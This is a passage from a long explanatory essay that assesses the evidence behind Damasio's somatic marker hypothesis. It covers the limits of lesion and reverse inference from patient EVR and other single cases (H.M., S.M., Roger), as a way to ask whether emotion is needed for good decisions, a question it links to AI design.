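Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, replaced the four decks with two simulated money machines. Players won or lost 10 points on each turn. One machine always had a 50% chance of winning, so its average gain was zero. In the first study, the other machine had a 70% chance of winning for 40 turns, for an average gain of 4 points per turn. Its chance then dropped without warning to 30%, for an average loss of 4. Like deck B, this machine looks good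 at first, but the researchers know exactly when the better choice changes. A second study lasted 200 turns and had two such changes. On every turn, players saw the results of both machines, including the one they had not chosen.

The 36 players in each study learned to prefer the better machine, and after a change they switched, though less completely. Their skin conductance before a choice did not reliably predict whether they would choose well. Losing produced a stronger skin response than winning in the first study, but not in the second.

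These studies are small. A researcher needs about 160 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .22 across people, so it is not surprising that groups of 36 or 41 failed to find one. Wright and Rakow themselves call for very large samples. The null results are compatible with a weak link between sweating and good choices, but not with a link so strong that losing it would ruin a person's decisions.

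All of this concerns healthy people. A signal could vary little among them, and losing it could still matter greatly. Similarly, differences in eyesight among healthy people explain little about who drives safely, but blind people cannot drive.

### People with little feedback from the body

That objection makes people who have lost most of the signal especially interesting. Jenkinson and colleagues list a 2001 study by North and O'Carroll among those that failed to support the somatic marker hypothesis. In that study, people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, who receive little sensation from most of the body, played the Iowa Gambling Task about as well as healthy people. In 2004 a team led by Heims also found no deficit on the task in patients with pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that damages the nerves that control reactions such as sweating and a racing heart.

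Both results are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a person needs a tight stomach or a pounding heart at the moment of choice, but they are weaker evidence against Damasio's full theory. A neck injury spares the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Autonomic failure usually begins in middle age or later, after the brain has had decades to learn how the body reacts, so the brain could simulate those reactions through Damasio's as-if route.

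*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further and calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotional feelings "rather overwhelming". If that is correct, sweating would be a by-product of emotion, and its absence in the skin conductance studies would not show that an emotion was missing.

### Risk, patience and fairness on paper

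If a lack of emotional signals causes bad decisions in general, vmPFC patients should also make bad decisions outside the card game. In *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, Leland and Grafman (2003) gave written questions to 17 men with vmPFC damage and 27 healthy people. They classified the patients by lesion location, which avoids the selection problem of 1994. They read Damasio's theory as predicting that the vmPFC group would take more risks, be less patient and treat other people less fairly.

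The questions about risk offered pairs of gambles with the same average payoff, such as a 45% chance of $2,000 or a 90% chance of $1,000, which both average $900. Out of nine such choices, the typical patient took the riskier gamble four times and the typical healthy person five times. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

To measure patience, the researchers asked people how much money they would want later instead of a given sum today. The median patient wanted $500 in a year to give up $100 now, while the median healthy person wanted $200. The patients' median answer was higher for nearly every sum and delay, but answers varied so widely that the overall difference was not statistically significant. The groups barely differed on when they wanted a free dinner at a French restaurant, with 11 of 17 patients (65%) and 17 of 25 healthy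 people (68%) choosing this weekend over the next.

The researchers also asked people to divide an imaginary $10 with a stranger who had no say. Patients kept $5.00 on average and healthy people kept $5.27. When the stranger could reject the offer and leave both people with nothing, patients and healthy people typically proposed an even split.

With only 17 patients, the study could have missed real differences. The answers about money and patience lean in the direction Damasio predicted, and a larger study might confirm this. One question appeared twice, and only eight of the 17 patients gave the same answer both times, compared with 18 of 26 healthy people. That difference was not significant either, but unstable preferences would fit EVR's behaviour better than a taste for risk would. The results on risk and fairness support Damasio's theory much less.

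Leland and Grafman suggest that the patients did well because their answers led to no wins or losses to react to, so healthy people had no emotional advantage. They propose that vmPFC patients lack the immediate emotions that arise during a game but can still consider emotions they expect to have later.

This fits the contrast with the card game but fits poorly with Damasio's view that the patients react to real losses but not imagined ones, a view supported by their sweating after turning a card. A simpler explanation is that the patients could reason about problems on paper, as EVR could. If so, the study does not contradict EVR's case. It repeats the finding that a patient can do well in an office, but does not show whether the same 17 men managed their own money sensibly.

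### When the patients do better

Damasio's story about the icy road suggested that weakened emotion might sometimes help. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested the idea with real stakes in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each person started with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so each dollar invested returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time would finish with $25 on average and would have only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

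The researchers tested 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion. Eight had lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is on the underside of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the vmPFC. The other seven had damage to the amygdala or to areas that register the state of the body. For comparison, they also tested 19 healthy people and seven patients with dorsolateral damage.

The 15 patients invested in 84% of rounds, compared with 58% for healthy people and 61% for the patients with dorsolateral damage. The biggest difference came after a loss, when healthy people invested only 41% of the time, although the loss did not change the odds of the next toss. The 15 patients invested about as often after a loss (85%) as after a win (84%).

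They also finished with the most money, $25.70 on average, compared with $22.80 for healthy people and $20.07 for the dorsolateral patients. These amounts exaggerate the advantage, because some groups had better luck with the coin tosses than others. Based on how often each group invested, their expected totals were about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00, respectively. The rate of investment is the fairer measure, and the first group still chose better by it.

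This study also has a selection problem. The patients came from the Iowa registry, and all 15 had already done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, while all seven dorsolateral patients had done well. The study therefore shows how people who fail that task handle a different gamble, not what damage to these areas usually does. The groups are also tiny, with only three patients who had amygdala damage and four who had damage to the areas that register the body.

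Even so, the result is useful because the same people failed one game and did well at another. Indifference to the last result could explain both. Ignoring a loss from deck B loses money in the card game because the loss gives information about the deck, but ignoring a loss is correct in the coin game, where it gives none. The patients may therefore have a weaker reaction to losses rather than a general inability to decide, and whether that harms them depends on the game. Shiv and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for research on when emotions help and when they interfere.

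A weaker reaction to losses might explain EVR's reckless partnership but, like poor reversal learning, it does not explain his hours of comparing restaurants.

### What survives

Later research supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from EVR's case. People with vmPFC damage tend to choose more cards from the losing decks. They can keep doing so for years, and may still pass tests of other frontal skills. Schneider and Koenigs list impaired value-based decision-making among the deficits that group studies have found after vmPFC damage, so the evidence no longer depends on EVR alone.

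Much less evidence supports the claim that vmPFC damage regularly produces a life like EVR's. Moore and colleagues note that few studies have checked whether brain-injured people who score badly on the card game also make risky decisions in real life. Finding out how often the damage ruins a person's affairs would require following everyone who had a particular operation, including those who went back to work and never saw a neurologist again. None of the studies above did this. Until one does, writers can cite EVR only as an example of what can happen after such an injury.

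## What a lesion can show about the function of a brain area

People with vmPFC damage tend to do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, but we can't tell from their scores what they have lost. The argument about AI assumes that the damage removed emotion and little else. Concluding from an injury that emotion is missing takes two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

Lesion inference uses an injury to work out what a brain area does. If a patient has lost an area and can no longer do something well, that area presumably helps healthy people do it. From EVR's case, one would conclude that good decisions depend on the vmPFC. Reverse inference instead uses a sign, such as EVR's low score, to infer a mental cause, such as a missing emotional signal.

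The reverse inference matters more for AI. An AI system has no vmPFC, so an engineer gains little from knowing where EVR's injury was, but it would be useful to know which process he was missing.

### Reasoning back from a low score

Reverse inference is best known as a problem in brain scanning. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of it. Researchers would see activity in an area that other studies had found active during a reward, and conclude that their own participants had found something rewarding. That conclusion is certain only if nothing but reward activates the area.

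In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article claiming that people literally love their iPhones, based on activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Poldrack replied in a letter that 44 other neuroscientists signed. He wrote that insula activity could reflect several mental processes and that, in studies of decision-making, it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones.

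Conclusions from behaviour have the same limitation, as Poldrack notes, so his analysis also applies to a low score on a card game. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such a conclusion:

P(E | low) = P(low | E) × P(E) ÷ [P(low | E) × P(E) + P(low | O) × P(O)]

E means the patient has faulty emotion, and O means the patient has some other fault instead. P(E) is how likely faulty emotion seemed before the test, and P(E | low) is how likely it seems after a low score.

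Some invented numbers show how little a low score may add. Suppose that 80% of patients with faulty emotion score low, that 50% of patients with another fault also do, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. Then

P(E | low) = 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So a test that detects most cases of faulty emotion raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.62. The ratio 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, is the Bayes factor, which measures how far the evidence shifts the odds. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a factor of 10 or more is strong.

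As an example, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If the probability that a task involved language started at 0.5, activity there would raise it to only 0.69. The Bayes factor was only 2.3, even though this is one of the best-known links between a brain area and an ability.

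A more selective sign would raise the probability. If only 10% of patients with other faults scored low, the invented 0.62 would become 0.89. Independent evidence could also justify starting from a higher probability. EVR's family and doctors had noticed his flatness, so someone might start at 0.8 and end at about 0.86. But that is the probability that his emotions were faulty, which hardly anyone disputes, not the probability that faulty emotions caused his low score.

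### What lesion inference takes for granted

Generalising from EVR's injury to the human brain assumes that all human brains are organised alike. They are roughly alike, but perhaps not enough to support the generalisation. Schneider and Koenigs describe several studies in which damage to the right vmPFC disrupted men's emotions, social behaviour and decisions, while women had comparable trouble only after damage on the left. They call this sex difference an interesting possibility and want larger studies. If it is real, EVR's mostly right-sided lesion is a poor guide even to what the same lesion would do to a woman.

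Lesions with the same name also differ in extent. In 2004 Camille and colleagues reported that vmPFC patients felt little regret after losing a gamble that they could have won. Ten years later, Levens and colleagues found normal regret in vmPFC patients whose lesions did not reach the neighbouring outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and impaired regret in people with damage to that outer part. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that some of the 2004 patients also had damage there, which may explain why they felt little regret.

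Inferring function from a lesion also requires assuming that the patient's behaviour is normal behaviour minus one component. This assumption may not hold for tumours like EVR's, which usually grow slowly and give the brain time to reorganise. His excellent memory therefore doesn't prove that the vmPFC plays no part in memory, since other tissue may have taken over. His bad decisions are better evidence, because if the brain had years to compensate and still failed, the vmPFC is probably hard to replace in decision-making.

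Some of EVR's odd behaviour may have been his way of coping with the damage rather than a direct loss of function. When he spent hours on seating plans and menus, he may have been trying to work out by calculation what he had once decided by feel. If so, we would have no reason to expect the same behaviour from a system that had never relied on feelings.

It is unclear how much the cause of the damage matters. Cipolotti and colleagues compared patients whose frontal lobe damage came from strokes, meningiomas and other tumours, and found no differences on four standard tests, including tests of abstract reasoning and verbal fluency. Other teams have found differences between stroke and tumour patients. None of the four tests measured emotion or everyday decisions, so the study is weak evidence that the cause doesn't matter in EVR's case.

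Inferring an area's function from a lesion also assumes that the lesion's effects stay local. EVR's injury had destroyed white matter in the right frontal lobe, including connections to cortex that the tumour never reached. An ability lost after such an injury may therefore have been produced elsewhere in the brain and only depended on connections through the damaged area.

Testing more patients does not by itself solve these problems. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* used constructed cases in which the areas contributing to a function were known in advance. Methods that examine the brain one location at a time attributed substantial contributions to several areas even when only one contributed. Methods that consider many areas together were much more accurate. Gläscher's study of 344 patients examined one small cube of the brain at a time, so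 its map of the gambling task may include tissue that the task does not depend on but that lesions tend to damage along with tissue that it does.

Newer methods still rely on similar assumptions. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (2026) describes a way to predict a patient's performance from how much of a chosen set of regions the lesion has damaged. The method allows for functions that depend on several areas, but it treats the deficit as proportional to the missing tissue.

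### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing two abilities in the same patient. EVR, who lost his judgement in business but kept his IQ, shows a single dissociation. But a patient may fail one task and pass another only because the first is harder. A slightly tired person may fail a difficult exam and pass an easy one even if both test the same ability.

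A double dissociation adds a second patient, or group, with the opposite pattern. In one that Camille and colleagues reported in 2011, patients with vmPFC damage had trouble learning which of two decks of cards paid better but could still learn which of two hand movements did. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, had the opposite problem. A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain both results, because each group managed the task that the other had trouble with.

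In that experiment, vmPFC patients learned well from gains and losses when they were choosing between movements. This is evidence against the view that they decide badly because gains and losses no longer affect them. A defender of the somatic marker hypothesis could reply that markers attach to things and situations, and that the brain learns the value of movements in some other way. If so, people can learn to make at least some good choices without markers.

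EVR's emotions and decision-making were both impaired, which is an association rather than a single or double dissociation. Associations are easy to misread as evidence that one impairment caused the other. A stroke on the left side of the brain, for example, often takes away speech and weakens the right arm because one artery supplies the tissue for both, not because the weak arm causes the loss of speech.

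To connect EVR's ruin to his flat emotions, researchers would need to know whether either occurs without the other. A person with equally flat emotions who managed money and work well would show that flat emotions alone are not enough to cause such ruin. Someone who had lively emotions but decided as badly as EVR after a similar injury would suggest that the vmPFC contributes something other than emotion.

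### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a double dissociation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. In a simulation accurate enough to run the original games, they disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

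Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation by the usual rules. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

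No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Each one is a small part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and Donkey Kong needs that circuit to start. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt it would apply to other games. They think lesions would be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation, but nobody knows how to make a brain use only one process at a time.

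Jonas and Kording list many differences between a brain and a microprocessor. A large mammal's brain is far more functionally specialised than the chip, and it can often compensate for lost tissue. EVR's lesion destroyed a whole region, which makes it more like removing the graphics chip than disabling a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but they deny that this amounts to understanding the machine.

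A story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) illustrates how much a large lesion can reveal. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and picks out the few with a specific video problem. All of these have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

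Damage to the vmPFC impairs emotional decision-making, but that may not be the area's function, just as running Donkey Kong is not the function of a transistor that the game needs. The vmPFC might perform a more basic operation that both feeling and choosing require, such as retrieving what usually follows from a situation.

### Lesion network mapping and the dispute over it

Since 2015, researchers have tried to make use of the distant effects of lesions with a method called lesion network mapping. Lesions in quite different places can cause the same symptom, and researchers use the method to look for a network that connects them. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for example, examined 61 lesions linked to aggression. The researchers had no scans of these patients from before their injuries, so they used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults. For each lesion, they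 mapped the places where activity normally rises and falls together with activity at the lesion site. They then overlaid the 61 maps to see which places most of the lesions had in common.

More than 200 papers have used the method, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (2026), Martijn van den Heuvel of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam began to doubt it in December 2024, when the published network for psychosis looked to him like the ones for addiction and depression. He then found much the same map for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. In January 2026 he and his colleagues published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, which reported that the method produced essentially the same map from imaginary lesions placed at random around the brain.

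A simplified formula shows how this can happen. If c(Lᵢ, v) is the normal strength of the connection between lesion i and some place v, a map made from n lesions gives v the score

(1/n) × [c(L₁, v) + c(L₂, v) + … + c(Lₙ, v)]

Every c comes from the same set of healthy brains. As the number of scattered lesions grows, the score approaches the average strength of v's connections to the whole brain, which does not depend on the patients' symptoms. Similarly, if you list the direct flights from any fifty random towns, the same few hub airports will be the most common destinations.

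Defenders of the method replied that they already knew about this overlap and corrected for it. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their data and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions, provided researchers compare each map with those for other conditions. Van den Heuvel doubted that extra tests could repair a method that draws every network from one set of connections. František Váša of King's College London, who has not used the method in his own work, thought the truth lay "somewhere in between". Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis.

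The best evidence so far favours a compromise. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape, and accepted only results stronger than the random placements produced. The map for 40 patients with visual deficits then showed mainly the visual system. The map for 43 patients with amnesia included the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the map for 20 people who stutter showed the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. The corrected maps for migraine and for a set of artificial lesions were empty.

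The migraine map may be empty for lack of data, because it used only 11 locations and these were areas of reduced grey matter, not lesions. But the method has passed a sensible test, since it finds the visual system in people with visual deficits and nothing in random data. Other researchers have adopted the same safeguard. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* compared its result with maps from randomly placed areas of tissue loss. Any earlier map made without such a comparison needs checking.

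Network mapping can't fix the argument from EVR. With only one patient, there are no other maps to overlay on his, so the result would be a list of areas that connect to the site of his lesion in healthy people. That list would include areas involved in emotion, memory and much else, and would not show which lost connection caused his bad decisions.

### What else goes wrong after vmPFC damage

The claim that vmPFC damage removes emotion and leaves everything else intact does not fit the group studies that Schneider and Koenigs review. Patients with this damage are more likely than other brain-injured people to confabulate, which means reporting false memories without intending to deceive. In one experiment, patients with a history of confabulation judged which words on a list belonged with going to bed, and then which words on the same list belonged with a visit to the doctor. They were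 more likely than other people to choose bedtime words again for the doctor's visit. They apparently couldn't put the old situation aside, and a similar failure might keep a card player choosing from a deck that has stopped paying.

Patients with vmPFC damage also have more trouble imagining the future. When researchers asked people to describe events that might happen in their lives, these patients chose events closer to the present than other participants did. Later studies found that they also had trouble constructing imaginary scenes. These findings lend some support to the idea that impaired thinking caused the patients' loss of feeling.

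Patients with vmPFC damage also come up with fewer workable options. Peters and colleagues asked what a person could do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay, and vmPFC patients offered fewer valid solutions than the comparison groups. In another study, patients searching for an apartment took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable ones. This closely resembles EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant, but it could be a problem with gathering and organising information.

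The preferences of vmPFC patients can be unstable even when little is at stake. When choosing between pairs of foods, colours or famous people, they contradict themselves more often than other people do, for example by preferring X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. In a 2017 experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. However, a study by Vaidya and Fellows found that such patients rated and chose things consistently, so the problem may depend on the task.

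EVR does not match all of this. He did well on tests of memory and of finding options, so a supporter of the emotional explanation can fairly say that neither was his problem. Unstable preferences are harder to rule out, because the experiments on them came more than twenty years after his case report.

The evidence about emotion is also mixed. Some of it supports Damasio. Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans, whether or not those other veterans had brain injuries. When asked about symptoms of depression, vmPFC patients reported normal levels of fatigue and poor sleep but much less sadness and guilt. But when Gillihan and colleagues induced different moods in the laboratory, vmPFC patients reported normal feelings. Their general disposition was also more negative than other people's.

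Anger often increases after vmPFC damage. Families and doctors describe many patients as irritable and easily frustrated, and Schneider and Koenigs point out that the somatic marker hypothesis does not explain this. Koenigs and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the patients lack insight into their own emotions. On this account, they don't notice their temper rising in time to restrain it, and they feel little guilt because they don't reflect on how their actions affect others. If that is right, the patients have lost a kind of self-monitoring, and some of the emotions it normally regulates grow stronger.

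All of this lowers the starting probability in Bayes' rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient has exactly one of five faults, all equally likely: in emotion, memory, imagination, finding options or keeping preferences stable. With the same 0.8 and 0.5 as before, a low score raises the probability of faulty emotion from 0.2 to about 0.29. Real patients may have several of these faults at once, which makes it even harder to tell which one caused a bad decision.

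Researchers have proposed single functions that might explain the whole list. The vmPFC might work out the subjective value of things, learn which response suits which context, or store general knowledge about familiar kinds of situation. Schneider and Koenigs do not think the evidence settles the matter, and they say different parts of the vmPFC may do different jobs. The claim that the vmPFC is where emotion enters into decisions is therefore one of several unsettled proposals.

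### Comparing one patient with a small control group

Before anyone explains a patient's deficit, they have to show that there is one. Researchers often compare a single patient with a handful of healthy people, whose average and spread are only estimates. John Crawford and David Howell dealt with this in *Comparing an individual's test score against norms derived from small samples* (1998). Their test is

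t = (patient − mean) ÷ (s × √((n + 1)/n))

where n is the number of controls and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose that ten controls have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the patient scores 30. Then

t = (30 − 50) ÷ (10 × √1.1) = −20 ÷ 10.49 ≈ −1.91

With n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is about 0.04, so an estimated 4% of healthy people would score this low. Treating the ten controls as the whole population would give about 2%, making the patient look nearly twice as unusual.

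A score as low as one healthy person in 25 would get is not very unusual, especially if the patient has taken many tests. A healthy person who takes twenty tests will, on average, get about one score that low. A single poor result from a long examination may therefore be due to chance, but repeated poor results, like EVR's in four sessions of the card game, are much harder to dismiss.

To show a dissociation, the difference between a patient's scores on two tasks has to be tested directly. Suppose the same patient scores 37 on a second task, for which the controls have the same mean and spread. That gives t = −1.24 and a p-value of about 0.12, so at the usual cut-off of 0.05 the patient counts as impaired on the first task but not on the second. But the two scores differ by only seven points. If healthy people's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, about a quarter of them would show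 a gap at least that large in the same direction.

This worry hardly applies to EVR's intelligence scores, because they were so good. The problem is with his everyday decisions, because nobody has a mean and standard deviation for bankruptcies or for hours spent choosing a restaurant. Plenty of people with intact brains lose money in partnerships that their friends warned them about. The main evidence that something was wrong is the sharp change after his illness, which these formulas can't measure.

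### Why averaging can hide the answer

Despite these weaknesses, the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that researchers should study single patients rather than groups. He developed the argument with Michael McCloskey in *The case for single-patient studies* (1988). They argued that an average is informative only if the patients have the same impairment. Researchers can't know this in advance, because patients with the same diagnosis, or with lesions in the same area, may have lost different abilities. They have to examine each patient in detail to find out, and after that, averaging the results adds nothing.

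Averaging across patients can hide the effects of a lesion. People with vmPFC damage are described both as deciding rashly and as deliberating too long. Suppose healthy people take ten minutes over some purchase, while five patients decide in one minute each and another five take 19. The patients' average is also ten minutes, though none of them took close to that. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that vmPFC damage has no effect on how long people deliberate.

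A single patient may have been unusual before the injury. Caramazza's answer was that a theory of the normal mind has to account for every patient's results, so a conclusion from one patient still has to fit the next patient's results. The next patient doesn't need to have the same symptoms, which makes this approach suitable for brain injuries, since no two are alike. *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* (2017), by Jared Medina and Simon Fischer-Baum, makes the related argument that large databases of brain scans are poorly suited to working out the steps in a mental process, and that detailed study of individual patients can fill the gap.

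This is a good defence, and it explains why EVR remains interesting after decades of group studies. A group average would have hidden the fact that he had an excellent memory and could think of many options. But Caramazza was defending inferences about how the mind's components fit together, drawn from patients tested on carefully matched tasks, not claims about how often an injury has some effect. His argument also doesn't support conclusions about EVR's emotions, which Damasio assessed largely through conversation and the impressions of EVR's family.

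The defence works best when the conclusion is modest and the tests are good. EVR's case alone refutes the assumption that anyone who does well on standard tests can manage their own life.

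## How other famous single cases have held up

Some of the conclusions neurologists have drawn from single patients have lasted much better than others. Researchers studied three patients, known as H.M., S.M. and Roger, for long enough to show which kinds of claim tend to survive.

### H.M. and two kinds of learning

Henry Molaison, whom journals called H.M. until his death in 2008, had epileptic seizures from the age of ten. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. His IQ was still above average and he could hold a normal conversation, but minutes later he would remember neither the conversation nor the other person.

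The psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M. could still learn a motor skill. She asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror, which makes beginners go wrong at the corners. He made fewer and fewer errors over three days and kept most of his improvement overnight, although each day he had no memory of having tried the task before.

Task difficulty, the usual alternative explanation for a single dissociation, cannot explain this one. Healthy people find mirror drawing difficult but remember meeting someone without trying, so H.M. kept the harder ability and lost the easier one. His results show that a person can learn a skill without remembering practising it.

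Later patients showed the same pattern. Roger, who lost his memory for events after a brain infection, traced a triangle in a mirror five times. His errors fell from 11 to 2 and his time from 44 seconds to 18. Five hours later he made only 3 errors, although he could not remember having done the task.

Neuroscience News' *Gone, But Not Forgotten* describes E.P., who developed amnesia at 70 after viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Larry Squire's team visited his home about 200 times. H.M. had learned a few new facts over the years, which led some researchers to suspect that facts enter memory by a separate route. E.P. learned none, and his hippocampus turned out to be destroyed on both sides. Squire concluded that H.M. had learned his few facts with the tissue he had left. That is plausible, though E.P. also had more extensive damage in other areas, which may have contributed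 to his inability to learn facts.

According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, Vladimir Bechterew had already reported in 1900 on a patient with severe memory loss whose autopsy showed damage around the hippocampus.

Animal experiments took longer to produce matching results. For many years, monkeys with similar lesions seemed to learn normally, partly because the usual tests repeated the same problem so often that a monkey could learn the answer as a habit. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin tested whether monkeys recognised an object they had seen only once, and those that had lost both the hippocampus and the amygdala did very badly. Later experiments showed that much of this deficit came from damage to the cortex next to these structures.

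The main advantage of animal work is that the experimenter chooses the lesion and can check it afterwards. In *Addition of fornix transection to frontal-temporal disconnection increases the impairment*, for example, researchers cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres that links the hippocampus to other areas, in three macaques whose frontal lobes they had already disconnected from the temporal lobes. The monkeys got worse at remembering which object belonged in which place. Brain slices confirmed that the earlier surgery had removed largely the tissue the researchers intended.

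### What the post-mortem changed

For decades the only account of H.M.'s lesion was Scoville's impression from the operation. His drawings showed a removal reaching 8 cm back from the tips of the temporal lobes. Brain scans in the 1990s suggested that he had removed less. After H.M. died, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues froze his brain, sliced it over 53 hours and built a three-dimensional model from 2,401 photographs. Their paper, *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning* (2014), confirmed that the lesion was smaller than Scoville had drawn, extending about 5.5 cm on the left and 4.4 cm on the right.

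H.M. still had about 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus on each side, and its cells looked healthy. However, he had only about 2% of the normal volume of entorhinal cortex on one side and 6.5% on the other, and most information reaches the hippocampus through this region. Annese and colleagues think that this disconnection did more to cause his amnesia than the loss of the front part of the hippocampus.

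This correction did not change the broad finding that H.M. could learn skills but could not remember events, whichever tissue was responsible. However, anyone who had used his case to show what happens without a hippocampus was wrong about the anatomy.

H.M.'s case was also less pure than its reputation suggests. He had lost most of his amygdala, his expression of emotion was subdued, he showed little initiative, and he had trouble reporting pain, hunger and thirst. The post-mortem found a small scar on the underside of his left frontal lobe, which Scoville may have caused when he lifted the lobe out of the way. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports an IQ of 116 at 44 and 112 in his early seventies, but argues that his language was impaired. The dissociation does not depend on his being a pure case, because none of this explains how he could improve at mirror drawing without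 remembering that he had practised.

### S.M. and fear

S.M., who became known as a woman without fear, has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that destroyed her amygdala on both sides. Her IQ and language are normal. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that she showed no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or haunted houses, and no fear when someone held her up at knifepoint.

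S.M. also had trouble recognising fear in photographs of faces. *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) found that damage to the amygdala on both sides was enough to cause this problem, but damage on one side was not. A natural explanation was that she could not recognise in others an emotion she did not feel herself.

Ten years later, Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues found a simpler explanation. They showed S.M. small parts of faces, thousands of times, to find out which parts she used to judge emotion. Healthy people relied on the eyes to recognise fear, but she did not. When she looked freely at a whole face, her gaze did not settle on the eyes. According to *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), her recognition of fearful faces became "entirely normal" when the researchers told her to look there. The improvement was temporary, but it showed that she could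 still recognise fear when she looked at the eyes, and that she had lost the tendency to look at them without being told.

This result is a reason for caution about EVR. S.M.'s deficit seemed emotional but came largely from where she looked. Researchers discovered this by changing one thing and seeing the deficit disappear. In a similar experiment, researchers might have given EVR ten minutes to choose a restaurant, to see whether he chose sensibly once somebody else ended the search.

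A few years later, an experiment disproved the claim that S.M. felt no fear. Researchers asked her and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air with 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a brief feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they called the feeling panic and said it was completely new to them. The senior author, John Wemmie, had expected them not to panic, because his earlier work had shown that a mouse's amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear.

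Only three of 12 healthy people panicked, and the team suggested that an intact amygdala may normally hold panic back. The evidence for this suggestion is thin. If six of 15 people are going to panic and the patients are no more prone to it than anyone else, the chance that all three patients will be among the six is

6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 ≈ 0.04

That is low enough to be interesting, but it is based on three people. One clear case would have been enough to show that someone can panic without a working amygdala, so that finding doesn't depend on this calculation.

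Before they inhaled the gas, many of the healthy people began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the three patients showed no fear. Justin Feinstein, the first author, concluded that danger signals from the outside world have to pass through the amygdala to cause fear, but signals from inside the body do not. Even this distinction may be too simple. S.M. has reported dread and worry in everyday life, and she has avoided medical treatment because earlier treatment hurt. Perhaps a threat from either source can cause fear without the amygdala if it is strong enough.

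Other evidence counts against a simple link between the amygdala and fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally, and that monkeys given amygdala lesions at two weeks old showed more fear than other monkeys when meeting members of their own species. Later scans also showed damage outside S.M.'s amygdala, in her entorhinal cortex and part of her vmPFC.

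### Roger and self-awareness

Roger was 28 when herpes encephalitis destroyed much of his brain in 1980. He lost about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. His medial prefrontal cortex (the inner surface of the front of the brain, which includes the vmPFC) was gone on the right and badly damaged on the left. Some researchers had proposed that self-awareness depends on one or another of these areas. If any of them was essential, Roger should have had serious trouble with self-awareness.

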